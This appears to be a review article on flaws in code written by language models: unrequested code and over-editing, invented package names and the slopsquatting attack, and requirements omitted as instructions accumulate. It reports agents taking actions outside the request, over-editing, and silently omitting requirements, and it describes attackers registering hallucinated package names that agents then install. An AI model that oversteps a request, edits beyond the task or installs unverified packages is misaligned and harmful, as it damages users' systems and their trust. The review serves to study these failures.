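# Reliability of code written by language models: invented content, omissions and how to verify it

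## Code that nobody asked for

A language model writes code one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and no separate step checks whether the job is complete. At every step, the model gives each possible next token a probability, including a marker that ends the text. Generation stops when the model picks that marker or the output reaches a length limit. Whether a model stops after the last line of a finished function therefore depends on how probable the end marker is at that point, compared with a blank line and the start of something else.

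Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token of a very large body of text and code, keeps the probability of stopping after a finished function low. The code examples are mostly whole files. A file ends once but may hold dozens of functions, so a finished function in the training data is usually followed by another function, a test or a comment. A model that has learned these frequencies well therefore keeps writing, which is correct by the standard of pretraining.

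### Running past the end of the function

Researchers noticed this behaviour early and mostly worked around it. *MultiPL-E* (2022), a benchmark for code generation in many programming languages, notes that a completion can run to the maximum length, 2,048 tokens for one model, so its evaluators cut the output wherever a new function began. *Multi-lingual Evaluation of Code Generation Models* (2022) reports that a model left to close a Java or C# class by itself "can go on to generate another function", so its evaluators closed the class for it. Trimming of this kind is fair for comparing correctness, but it meant that readers could not tell from the published scores how much extra code the models wrote.

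Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *When to Stop?*, measured how much excess output code models produce. They gave five models 100 short problems in each of four languages (Python, JavaScript, Go and C++), for a total of 2,000 outputs. Each prompt contained a function's signature, a comment with the requirement and a few test cases. Three experienced programmers marked the line after which they could cut each output without changing what the code did. Depending on the model and the language, 59% to 100% of outputs contained excess. The Python answers from the smallest model, CodeLlama-7B, required 51 tokens on average, but all of them ran to the 300-token limit. Some outputs continued with unrelated functions, others with test code. In a few, the model repeated comments until the limit and never wrote a solution. The models are several generations old, so the percentages do not describe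 today's assistants.

How much surplus code a model writes depends on its probability of stopping at the end of each function. Suppose that probability is 0.6 at the point where the model should stop and at every boundary after it, and that the model writes one more function whenever it doesn't stop. Then 40% of outputs run over, and the probability of exactly *k* surplus functions is 0.6 × 0.4^*k*. That means 24% of outputs have one surplus function, 9.6% have two and 6.4% have three or more. The average number of surplus functions is 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67, across all outputs and 1/0.6, or about 1.67, among those that run over. At 60 tokens per function, the model wastes an average of 40 tokens per request. If the stopping probability were 0.02, 98% of outputs would run over and the average across all outputs would be 49 surplus functions, so in practice only the length limit would end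 them.

In real models, the probability of stopping varies from one possible stopping point to the next. In JavaScript, CodeLlama-34B continued past the first such point in 98% of its outputs, but it usually stopped at a later one, and only 3% of outputs reached the length limit. The average output was 158 tokens long, when 82 would have been enough.

To stop generation in time, Guo and colleagues attached a small classifier to each model and left the model unchanged. The classifier reads the model's internal state at each token and estimates whether the needed code is complete. To train it, they collected outputs that ran over, used a syntax analyser to find the requested function and every function it calls, and labelled the first line after that as the place to stop. ChatGPT labelled the cases that syntax alone could not settle, such as endless comments. One wrong guess in the middle of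 a line would leave broken code, so the system takes a majority vote over the line's tokens before it stops. Generation became 1.34 to 4.52 times as fast, while the share of problems solved changed by no more than 0.2 percentage points. Without the vote, CodeLlama-13B's share fell by two points in Python. The success of such a simple classifier suggests that the models' internal states already separated finished from unfinished code, but that this information had too little weight in the choice of the next token.

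### Surplus inside code that works

Current assistants and agents (models that edit files and run commands on their own) generally stop when the answer is complete, so the unrequested code they produce is inside the answer. It may be an extra option, a fallback for a case that cannot occur, a retry, a helper that duplicates one already in the project, or an edit to an unrelated file. A developer can easily delete a stray function at the end of the output, but has to read this code before removing it because it is part of the execution path for the task.

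Measuring unnecessary edits requires knowing the smallest edit that would work. *When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) took 400 correct Python functions, about ten lines long on average, and injected one or two small bugs into each, so that the minimal repair was to undo the damage. For each repair that passed the tests, the paper counted the tokens changed as a fraction of the function's length, then subtracted the same figure for the minimal repair. Across 50 model settings the average excess was 0.195, meaning that repairs changed, on average, about a fifth of the function beyond what the bug required. One function had an off-by-one error that could be fixed by changing a single line. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, adding input validation, type conversion, handling of missing values and resampling. Its version and the one-line fix pass the same five tests.

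Zhu and colleagues also had a model sort the 530 most excessive repairs into overlapping categories. Broad defensive checks and fallbacks appeared in 64% of them, a rewritten data flow in 63%, changed outputs or side effects in 35%, and added features such as richer plots in 24%. A human annotator audited 100 high-excess repairs and found unnecessary edits in 79 and legitimate alternative fixes in 17, so the measure somewhat overstates the problem.

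The results are better for whole projects. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) examined 7,660 successful patches by 18 models, including some from this autumn. They split each patch into blocks of changed lines, removed one block at a time and reran the task's tests. If the tests still passed, they counted the block as unneeded. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 Python tasks from real projects, the agents' patches changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers' own, but most of the extra edits were tests and documentation. In the average agent patch, 11% of the blocks of actual code were unneeded, compared with about 14% in the average developer patch.

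That comparison depends on the check used. Tests do not cover everything a patch is meant to do, so Goel and colleagues tried a second check that also counts a block as needed when its effect on behaviour matches that of the developer's patch. Under this check, the agents went from 2.3 points ahead of the developers to 4.5 points behind. The check arguably favours developers, because it uses their patches as the reference. On DeepSWE, a set of longer tasks in five languages, code made up 58% of the extra edits. About a fifth of the agents' code blocks were unneeded, again close to the developers' share, and the models that solved more tasks tended to leave more unneeded code.

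Goel and colleagues ran the code with and without the unneeded blocks on extra inputs and found that 89% of the blocks changed its behaviour, for instance by raising or swallowing an exception on an input close to the tested ones. The other 11% were inert guards or duplicate checks. A reviewer therefore cannot assume that an unneeded block is harmless.

Suppose a model writes four faulty versions of a function that refunds orders for an online shop. Version A calls a function that does not exist, version B contains code nobody requested, version C leaves out a requirement, and version D hides errors. The unrequested code in version B retries the call to the payment service. If the service does not answer within five seconds, the function sends the request again, up to three attempts in total. This can refund the customer more than once, because the service may have paid out 20 euros on a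 100-euro order and been slow to confirm it. Unless every attempt carries the same identifier, so that the service can recognise a repeat, the customer may receive 40 or 60 euros. The problem is easy to miss because retrying looks like good practice, and a test with a simulated service that answers at once never triggers the retry.

*Adversarial Review* (2026) describes an issue in the astronomy library Astropy that called for one new argument, `header_rows`, in a class that writes tables. A model working alone produced a 24-line patch that passed the hidden tests, which were not shown to the model. In a second set-up, the planning stage included a question from a reviewing model about what would happen if a user called `read()` separately. In response, the agent wrote a 32-line patch that added a `read()` method and removed an existing class variable. This patch failed the hidden tests.

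Agents can exceed a request through their actions as well as their code. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, set up 500 harmless tasks in which a mistake was tempting, such as cleaning up a folder that also held the only copy of a production password file. Over about 7,500 runs, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI took at least one action outside the request in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the product and the model. OpenHands, which asks before continuing, did so in 0.2% to 4.5%. With the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% across products, so it depends heavily on the software around the model. These rates don't apply to ordinary work, because the study kept only scenarios that a careful agent would handle correctly and a careless one would not.

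### How much of this pretraining explains

Guo and colleagues believed that excess output came mainly from pretraining on files with several functions, tests and comments. This explanation fits their results, because the surplus consisted of the things that such files contain, and their prompts looked like the opening lines of a file. But they did not test it. A direct test would compare models pretrained on whole files with models pretrained on single functions.

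The evidence is mixed on whether later training on pairs of questions and answers reduces excess code. It should help if pretraining is the cause, since those answers end where the solution ends. Guo and colleagues compared CodeLlama-34B with Phind-CodeLlama, a version fine-tuned on programming problems and their solutions. The share of outputs with excess fell from 97% to 59% in Python and from 100% to 90% in C++. It fell from 98% to 81% in JavaScript, although the average output grew longer, and rose from 98% to 99% in Go.

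Chang, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers*, found a shift in the opposite direction, with extra code making up a larger share of failures after instruction tuning. They compared base models with instruction-tuned versions and sorted samples of failed outputs by hand. On a task that asks for one missing line inside a function, extra code accounted for 10% of failures in the base Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and 48% in the tuned version. For DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, the share rose from 42% to 94%. The tuned Qwen model also failed more often, so its increase wasn't merely the result of other failures disappearing. Multiplying Qwen's failure rate by the share of failures due to extra code gives roughly 3% of all its outputs before tuning and 18% after.

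The results were different when the same models had to write a whole method. Extra code rose from 6% to 48% of the Qwen model's failures, while stray prose fell from 52% to 6%, so tuning changed the kind of surplus more than the amount. These are all small open models, and filling a gap relies on a special prompt format from pretraining that instruction tuning may disrupt. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the view that pretraining supplies the surplus and later training only removes it.

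The pretraining account is even harder to extend to today's over-editing, which is not mainly a failure to stop. Stopping earlier fixed the problem in 2024, but when Goel and colleagues rewound each agent's work to the first moment at which its own tests all passed, the share of needed code blocks rose only from 0.700 to 0.710. Most of the surplus was already there. Agents had written 83% of it while constructing the fix, and almost none was left over from debugging. Over-editing also varies widely between models. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 had an excess of 0.07, compared with 0.30 for GPT-5.5, and Opus also solved more of the tasks. All of these models were pretrained on code, so pretraining in general cannot account for a fourfold difference, though differences in the data might.

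The wording of the prompt also has a large effect. When Zhu and colleagues added a clause asking the model to keep as much of the original code as possible, average excess fell from 0.195 to 0.131 and the share of correct repairs rose by 2.3 points. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) describes a pilot in which Qu and colleagues ran GLM-4.6 in Claude Code on 76 paired scenarios. They saw no out-of-scope actions when the prompt spelled out what was allowed, and a rate of 17.1% when they deleted that passage. Anthropic's *Anti-Overengineering Prompt*, guidance for its Opus 4.5 model, likewise rules out error handling for "scenarios that can't happen". The models can therefore often make small edits, but this doesn't explain why they so often make large ones when the prompt lacks such instructions.

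A rival explanation is post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant through examples, human ratings and automatic rewards. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) suggests that human raters may unconsciously associate longer answers with better ones, and that reward models, which learn to predict such ratings, pick up the association. The review *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports two related findings, from studies that did not examine code quality. One study traced most of the improvement in reward during training on human feedback to longer responses, and the other found that a common reinforcement-learning algorithm artificially lengthens answers, especially wrong ones.

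Not all reward models favour length. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five of them on choosing between a correct and an incorrect solution to school mathematics problems. One model chose correctly 84% of the time when the correct solution was wordy and 50% of the time when it was concise. The other four did better when the correct solution was concise.

Post-training could also produce surplus code even if it doesn't favor length. A reward that checks only whether tests pass does not penalize 60 unnecessary lines, and a defensive check may occasionally make a failing answer pass. In a post on X, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2025) complained that reinforcement learning had left models "mortally terrified of exceptions", which is one practitioner's impression. An experiment by Zhu and colleagues comes closer to evidence. When they trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with a reward for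 correct repairs alone, its excess was 0.189. When the reward also penalized unnecessary edits, the excess was 0.050 and slightly more of the repairs were correct.

On balance, pretraining is a good explanation for base models that run past the end of a function, and post-training is the more likely source of the defensive checks and unrequested features in current tools. The evidence for the role of post-training is indirect. The reward comparison by Zhu and colleagues shows that training can remove over-editing, but not that training caused it, and it covers only one small model repairing short functions.

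## Packages, functions and parameters that do not exist

Most programs rely on packages, which are bundles of code that other people have published. A program has to name a package to use it, often in a line that begins with `import`, and a language model may invent that name. It may also name a real package but call a function that the package lacks, or pass a parameter (a named setting) that the function does not accept.

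### How an invented name arises

Suppose a developer asks for Python code that sends messages through a texting service called Acme Text. Once the model has written `import`, Python's grammar requires a name. The model usually builds the name from several tokens, following patterns it learned from many examples. Companies often name a library after the product, sometimes with an ending such as `client` or `sdk`, so `acmetext` and `acmetext_client` are both likely. If the company never published a library, or published it under another name, the most likely continuation may be a package that does not exist. The following lines have to fit the import, so the model then calls `acmetext.send()`, which is also invented.

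Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, puts the number of valid package names at about 857,000 on PyPI, the public registry for Python, and 4.2 million on npm, the registry for JavaScript. Many of these names appear rarely or never in training text. Unless the software around the model supplies a list of valid names, the model has only its learned probabilities, which can be high for a well-formed name that does not exist.

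Some errors arise because software changes over time. A model cannot know about packages published after its training data ends, and libraries rename or remove functions between versions, so the data may mix calls that never worked together. *Importing Phantoms* (Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts a package as invented if it was first registered after the model's training cutoff, even though the package exists. In *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024), all 16 models invented more Python package names when the questions concerned recently popular topics, by about 10% on average. Only 133 of the 76,489 distinct invented names belonged to packages that had since disappeared from PyPI.

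Names also carry over from other languages. Of the Python names in the same study, 8.7% were real JavaScript packages, while eight other registries together accounted for less than 1%. Within Python, a package can have one name for installing and another for importing. A programmer installs `tabula-py`, which extracts tables from PDF files, but writes `import tabula`. A model that uses the second name for both steps recommends the wrong package. Schipper (2026) found in *Slopsquatting* that `tabula` is an unrelated tool for formatting text tables, last updated in 2012.

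Models can often tell real package names from invented ones. When Spracklen and colleagues asked four models whether particular packages were valid, three answered correctly more than 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The fourth, CodeLlama, called most names valid. A model can therefore write a package name that it would call invalid if asked separately.

### Why rare facts lead to errors

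A statistical argument explains why pretraining leaves a model prone to such errors even when its training text contains no mistakes. Kalai and Vempala introduced it in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues extended it in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) to cover prompts and answers such as "I don't know". The argument applies to base models, which have only been pretrained, and to facts that follow no pattern, such as the birthdays of little-known people.

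Suppose the training text consists of 100 million questions with answers, some repeated many times and 20 million appearing exactly once. An estimator due to Alan Turing uses the share of one-off examples, here 20%, to estimate the probability that the next question will be one the text never contained. The model may well memorise the facts that appear once, but their number indicates how many facts are missing from the text. When asked for a missing birthday, the model has a 1 in 365 chance of guessing correctly. It could decline to answer, but pretraining rewards it for matching the training text, which mostly gives dates.

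Under these assumptions, Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*.

Here *N* is the number of training examples, *s* is the number of questions answered exactly once divided by *N*, and *m* is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question. *δ* measures one kind of miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of the model's own outputs and the share of responses in real text to which the model gives a probability above 1/*m*. Pretraining tends to make *δ* small, because a model with a large *δ* could reduce its prediction error just by rescaling those probabilities.

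With *s* = 0.2, *m* = 364, *N* = 100 million and *δ* = 0, the lower bound on the error rate is 0.2 − 0.0055 − 0.0146, or about 18%. By the same theorem, some calibrated model can keep its error rate to about 20.1%, so the lower bound is close to what is achievable. With only a million examples and the same *s*, the correction for chance is larger and the lower bound drops to 7.7%. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but its *δ* is large, so it does not contradict the theorem.

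The theorem does not predict how many package names a model will invent. It assumes that each question has one correct answer (apart from "I don't know"), drawn at random and independently of the others. But package names follow conventions, so a model can sometimes guess one correctly, and a coding task often has several solutions, including some that need no package. The theorem also counts every wrong answer as an error, including a real package that does the wrong job. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, treated the 2023 bound as an exact equation and found that the coefficients varied widely with the model and the data. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one form of that bound gives no information when the corpus is large relative to the number of plausible unseen statements. Kalai and colleagues reject the idea that all language models must hallucinate,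 since a system could answer from a database and abstain when the database has no answer.

They argue that the errors survive post-training because of how models are graded. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine mark answers only as right or wrong, and none gives full credit for admitting uncertainty. If a model has a 30% chance of recalling a function's name correctly, guessing scores 0.3 points on average and abstaining scores zero. If a wrong answer were scored −1, guessing would average 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points, and abstaining would be better.

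SWE-bench, which grades code patches by running tests, is one of the nine. But a patch that crashes on an invented name fails its tests, so this grading favours a working alternative if the model has one. It encourages a guess only when the model would otherwise have to leave the task unfinished or ask for help. Kalai and colleagues analysed the scoring rules but did not train models under different ones, so the size of the effect on code is unknown.

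### How often models invent packages

Spracklen and colleagues carried out the first large study, with models from 2023 and early 2024. They collected 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript, using questions from Stack Overflow and tasks that a model wrote from package descriptions. They took package names from install commands in the answers. They also asked each model which packages its code needed and which would suit the original task. Install commands appeared in only 7% of the output, so the results mostly describe packages that models recommended when asked.

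Of 2.23 million recommended packages, 19.7% did not exist. The average rate was 5.2% for the commercial models, all from OpenAI's GPT series, and 21.7% for the open ones. To test for recurrence, the researchers took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each ten more times. The name came back every time in 43% of cases and never in 39%. A name with a 90% chance of appearing in each run would appear in all ten only 35% of the time, so many of the recurring names must have been close to certain to appear in each run. Always choosing the most probable token would not remove them. Of the distinct invented names, 81% each came from only one of the 16 models.

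Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026 and checked the names against the live registries in November. The share of package mentions that were invented ranged from 3.6% (Claude Haiku 4.5) to 5.0% (GPT-5.4-mini). The open model, DeepSeek V3.2, was similar to the commercial ones at 4.8%. Between 2.2% and 3.4% of answers contained at least one invented name. All five models invented names more often in Python than in JavaScript, the reverse of the 2024 result.

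The comparison with 2024 is approximate, because Churilov took names from install commands and import lines and did not ask the models follow-up questions. The prompts had also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training, which would lower the rates. Unlike a coding agent, the models could not look anything up. The newest model came out in March 2026, so the figures may not hold for later releases.

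Smaller models still have much higher rates. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports an average package hallucination rate of 24.7% for Python across eight models, including some with fewer than two billion parameters (here, the numbers a model learns, not function parameters).

Evidence is mixed on whether current models still invent the same names. *WildCode Revisited* (2025), which used prompts from real users, found that newer models invented fewer packages and that most of the invented names appeared only once. Churilov used many more prompts and found 104 names that all five models invented. The models may share these names because tutorials refer to a package by its import name, and every provider trains on similar tutorials.

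These rates depend heavily on how researchers decide that a package is invented. Churilov's earlier figures were about a quarter higher, mainly because they counted correct import lines as invented packages when the imported name differed from the package's name. In the study of eight models, counting Python's built-in modules as invented packages would have raised the average from 24.7% to 32.3%.

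The main study of Rust, a systems programming language whose packages are called crates, has the same problem. In *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026) gave six models 2,794 tasks and extracted 48,494 crate references, of which 22.2% matched no known crate. The rates ranged from 16.2% to 26.9% across the models, which included GPT-5, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But 45% of the unmatched names belonged to real modules (subdivisions of a crate), such as `thread` in Rust's standard library. Excluding those reduces the overall rate to roughly 12%.

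Even 12% may be too high, because the extraction rule treats any name before a double colon as a crate, and correct Rust code also puts type names there. The ten most frequent "invented" names include `trefcell`, `tu32` and `thashset`, which look like the ordinary Rust types `RefCell`, `u32` and `HashSet` with a stray `t` in front, perhaps left over from a tab character. Zheng and colleagues also found that 86% of the names outside the module group were within five character edits of a real crate. Their examples include `httpresponse` and `genericarray`, but `HttpResponse` and `GenericArray` are types in existing libraries, so some of these names may also come from correct code.

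An extraction problem could also help explain why model size made no difference. The rate was 20.4% for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters and 20.1% for one with 32 billion. Zheng and colleagues suggest instead that the models had seen too little Rust for size to help. Their evidence that some names came from other languages and platforms is more convincing. Of the frequent non-module names, 38.9% clearly did, such as `winuser`, which comes from Windows.

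### Invented names inside a project

A company's private code isn't in public training data, so a model can only learn its function names from the prompt. This matters most for autocomplete, where the model fills a gap in a file while the programmer types. Suggestions have to appear within a few hundred milliseconds, so products use small models, typically with three to seven billion parameters. If the prompt shows a class called `Order` but not the file that defines it, `order.get_total()` is a reasonable guess even if the project's method is called `amount_due()`.

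In *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains*, Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026) addressed invented methods, parameters, variables and imports. They took about 400,000 gaps from public code in eight languages and had three larger models write plausible wrong completions for each. In the main experiment, they trained small models only on the developers' real lines, using a balanced set of 100,000 examples. On Delulu, a benchmark for these four errors, the share of suggestions identical to the developer's line rose by 18.8 percentage points for a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model and by 12.8 points for a three-billion-parameter one.

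The larger model improved in every language and on every type of error, so more training on gaps of this kind helps. But the scores do not measure how often models invent names in everyday use, because the benchmark consists of places where such errors are likely, and a suggestion can differ from the developer's line and still be correct.

### When someone registers the name

If nobody has registered a package name that a model invented, trying to install it fails harmlessly. But anyone can publish on PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads. An attacker can look for names that models invent repeatedly and publish malicious packages under them. A developer who follows the model's suggestion then installs the attacker's code, which may run during installation. Security researchers call this slopsquatting. AI agents that install packages themselves are exposed too. *'HalluSquatting'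 Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a demonstration in which researchers used invented names to run their own code through popular AI assistants.

Checking that a package exists does not remove the risk, because an attacker's package also exists and may come with convincing documentation (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, *Package Hallucinations*, 2025).

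So far, few invented package names seem to have been registered. Of the 2,282 that Churilov collected, 25 were registered within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Churilov did not inspect the code of most of the others, some of which may belong to researchers or defenders. A list of the 104 names that all five models invented was accidentally public for most of that time. Only one of them was registered, but the sample was too small to rule out a moderate effect of publication. The models also suggested at least 23 names of malicious packages that the registries had previously found and removed.

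### Does running the code expose the error?

The programmer Simon Willison argues in *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes* (2025) that invented names are the least harmful mistakes a model makes in code, because a call to a missing function produces an error as soon as the code runs. The developer can fix it or paste the error back into the model, and agents that run their own code do this automatically. An invented fact in an essay produces no such error. Willison is more concerned about code that runs but does the wrong thing, and insists that developers try the code themselves.

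In the ordinary case, an invented package is unregistered, so the program fails as soon as it reaches the import line, and the error message includes the missing name. This suggests that single-answer studies overstate how many invented names remain in code that an agent has run and corrected.

Invented package names that someone has registered are an exception, because running the code requires installing the package first. The automatic repair that Willison describes could make this worse, since an agent may respond to a "module not found" message by installing an attacker's package of that name. This is probably uncommon, as about 1% of invented names were registered within six months in Churilov's data, but one malicious package can do far more damage than many failed imports.

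Another exception is code that rarely runs. Python looks up a function's name only when it executes the line, so a call to a missing function can go unnoticed in a branch that handles errors. In the refund example, the branch for an unanswered payment request might call `payments.get_refund_status()`, which the payment library does not have. If one request in 1,000 goes unanswered and the developer tries the refund function 50 times, the chance of reaching that branch is about 5%. When a request later goes unanswered, the program would crash before it could check whether the customer had already received the money. Willison acknowledges the general problem and recalls regretting that he assumed a rarely used branch worked. A compiler for a language such as Rust or Java would normally reject the call wherever it appeared.

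Invented parameters are harder to notice because some functions ignore unknown ones. JavaScript libraries often accept options as a single object and read only the fields they support. A Python function can also be written to accept any named argument and discard the ones it doesn't use.

Erfanian and colleagues do not separate parameters that cause an error from those that a function ignores, so they give no rate for ignored parameters. Their closest example is a wrong value for a real setting. A function was supposed to return 1 as its first identifier. The model started the counter at 1, but the existing code added one before returning it, so the first identifier was 2. The code ran, and a test that checked only whether the identifiers increased would have passed.

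An ignored parameter can have more serious effects in the refund example. Suppose the model adds the option `preventDuplicates: true` to the payment request, but the payment library has no such option and discards it. An ordinary refund still works, so running the code once doesn't reveal the error. To find it, the developer would have to delay the service's reply until the program retries, then check whether the customer was refunded twice.

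## Stated requirements that the code leaves out

Code omits a stated requirement when the request, or a document supplied with it, says that the program must do something and no part of the program does it. Unlike an ignored parameter, which has no effect but still appears in the code, an omitted requirement leaves nothing for a reader to see.

Suppose the request for the refund function requires that total refunds on an order never exceed what the customer paid. Version C sends the money and records the refund but doesn't add up the earlier refunds. If a clerk refunds 60 euros twice on a 100-euro order, both payments go through and the customer receives 120 euros.

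Several other problems resemble an omitted requirement. If the output reaches its length limit halfway through the function, the code is unfinished and usually won't run. If the code calls `check_refund_limit()` but the body of that function is only `pass`, Python's instruction to do nothing, the function is a placeholder that doesn't perform the check. If the check compares the total with the catalogue price when the customer paid a discounted one, the code has altered the requirement. If the answer includes a note that this version does not track earlier refunds, the omission is a deliberate simplification, which the developer can accept or reject. Nobody can observe a model's intentions directly, so the practical test of a deliberate simplification is whether the answer discloses it.

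### Twenty requirements at 97% each

A small failure rate for each requirement can mean a large failure rate for the whole program. If a model meets each of 20 requirements with probability 0.97, independently of the others, it meets all 20 in about 54% of programs (0.97^20). It misses exactly one in about 34% and two or more in about 12%. To have a 95% chance of meeting all 20, it would have to meet each one with probability of about 0.997.

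Failures are probably not independent, however. They coincide when several requirements depend on the same piece of code. If the program has no function that adds up earlier refunds, it can neither enforce the limit nor show how much the customer can still claim. When failures coincide, the same number of misses falls on fewer programs, so more programs are complete. Conflicts between requirements spread the misses over more programs, so fewer are complete. If each requirement is still met 97% of the time, the chance of a complete program could be as high as 97%, if all the misses fell on the same programs, or as low as 40%, if no program missed more than one requirement.

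Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) tested the multiplication rule on code in *When Instructions Multiply*. They added one to six style rules, such as a maximum line length, to short Python problems and checked each rule automatically. When they multiplied the success rates measured for each rule alone, the prediction for six rules was off by 31 percentage points on average. When they multiplied the rates measured with all six rules present, it was off by only one point. Failures were therefore close to independent within a given set of rules, but models followed individual rules less reliably when more rules were added.

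In one extreme case, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to the line limit in 97% of programs when that was the only rule, but in only 2% when there were five others. One possible reason is that another rule required a licence notice, whose standard text may have exceeded the limit.

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, also found little dependence between failures. Fifteen models, up to GPT-5.5, wrote short texts that had to meet one to twelve constraints. For a given model and number of constraints, the average correlation between the failures of two constraints was 0.067. The strongest correlations were between constraints that depended on the same feature of the text. For example, an essay with the wrong number of sentences failed every constraint that depended on that number.

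Even when failures are nearly independent, multiplying an average success rate by itself can give a misleading estimate of how often a model meets every requirement. With eight constraints, Vasileva's models met each one 41% of the time on average, which would imply meeting all eight in fewer than 0.1% of texts. They did so in 5.7%, probably in large part because the average mixes strong and weak models. The 97% in the example can mislead in the same way if it averages over easy and hard tasks. If the rate is 99% on half of the tasks and 95% on the other half, the model meets all 20 requirements about 59% of the time.

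*Instruction Stacking Collapse* (Anand and Chattaraj, 2026) provides more evidence of conflict. It tested every pair from a set of 22 instructions. Fifteen pairs were logically impossible to satisfy together. Of the rest, about 12% failed together significantly more often than their separate success rates predicted, although the paper's 95% interval, 4.6% to 11.6%, lies just below that estimate. In one case, GPT-5-mini received eight instructions and followed the one that asked for JSON, a strict data format, which ruled out four of the others, including those for a heading and all-lowercase text.

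*Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) uses the term "soft conflict" for two instructions that are hard, but not impossible, to follow together. In the refund example, the requirements to answer within two seconds and to wait for the payment service's confirmation could be in soft conflict. Harada and colleagues deliberately chose rules that did not conflict, so the near-independence of those rules may not carry over to ordinary requests.

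### How compliance falls as instructions accumulate

In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, the best-known experiment on the number of instructions, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) tested a very simple kind of requirement. They asked 20 models to write a business report that included a list of specified words, and they lengthened the list from 10 to 500 words in steps of ten, running each step five times. With ten words, nearly all the models included more than 90% of them. With 500, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, included 69% and the weakest, Llama 4 Scout, included 7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, which both reason at length before answering, stayed close to 100% up to about 150 words, while GPT-4o included only 49% at 100 words.

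Jaroslawicz and colleagues counted a word as altered if the report contained only a close variant, such as "accountable" for "accountability", and as omitted if it contained neither the word nor a variant. Omissions made up a larger share of errors as the list grew. For GPT-4o, the published ratios imply a share of about 35% with 50 words, 80% with 100 and 93% with 500. With 500 words, the share was roughly 80% to 97% in every model. A model that rated the reports' coherence gave most systems similar scores at every list length, so most of the reports still read well.

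Position in the list mattered most when the list was moderately long. With 100 words, GPT-4.1 mini missed words in the last third of the list 3.4 times as often as words in the first third. With 500 words, the ratio was 1.6 because errors occurred throughout the list.

Newer models do far better on this test. *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* describes a May 2026 rerun by Arize, which sells monitoring software for AI agents. Current models included all 500 words, so Arize lengthened the list. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to leave words out at about 750, while GPT-5.5 still included 99% of 5,000. On longer lists, GPT-5.5's output sometimes stopped partway with an explanation that the request was impractical, which is less likely to mislead users than an omission without notice.

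Models can follow far fewer rules when the rules are more varied and all of them have to hold. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) gave five models between 10 and 160 rules for a short essay. Five rules were always present, including a word-count range, an exact number of paragraphs and a fixed closing sentence. The others required or banned particular words. Claude Sonnet 5 followed every rule in 94% of essays with 10 rules, 75% with 20, 24% with 40 and none with 80. No model followed all 80 rules in more than 2% of essays.

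Sonnet 5's results also show that the model follows each rule less reliably when it has more rules to follow. If the second 20 rules had been as easy as the first 20 and independent of them, the model would have followed all 40 in 56% of essays (0.75²). It did so in only 24%, even though the added rules were simple requirements about words.

Eliav also varied how the rules were presented and found that no format worked best for every model. Choosing between plain text and markdown, a notation for headings and lists, usually changed compliance by only a few percentage points. Gemini Flash was an exception. With 40 rules, its compliance was 18 percentage points lower when the rules were written as flowing prose than as plain text. Its answers to the prose prompts often contained fragments of what looked like internal checking instead of the essay.

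The rules could also go in the system prompt, which holds standing instructions, or in the user's message. With 160 rules, putting them in the user's message raised compliance by 6.6 points for Claude Haiku, lowered it by 8.7 points for Gemini Flash and made no clear difference for Sonnet 5. Neither placement prevented the collapse in perfect answers.

Arize's and Eliav's results are compatible because including a word is one of the easiest requirements to meet. In Vasileva's study, models included the required words 98% of the time when that was the only requirement and 80% of the time on average over all prompts. For an exact number of sentences, the figures were 100% and 54%. A required word needs to appear only once, whereas a sentence count depends on the whole text. The same distinction probably matters in software. Adding an export button is a local task, but logging every change to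 an order affects every function that changes one.

Evidence from code is more limited. Anand and Chattaraj repeated their experiment with programming problems and again found a large decline. When given 20 instructions, GPT-5-mini followed about 44% of them. But most of the instructions concerned the form of the answer, not what the program did. The same is true of Harada and colleagues' style rules.

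### Long prompts and long conversations

A model can also miss a requirement because too much other text surrounds it. In MMMT-IF, a benchmark reviewed in *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026), requirements about the form of the answers accumulated over a conversation of up to 20 turns. Repeating all of them at the end of the input raised compliance by an average of 22.3 percentage points, so part of the difficulty lay in picking the requirements out of the conversation. Those models date from 2024, but in SEQUOR, a 2026 benchmark in the same review, compliance with even a single constraint fell by more than 11% over 50 turns.

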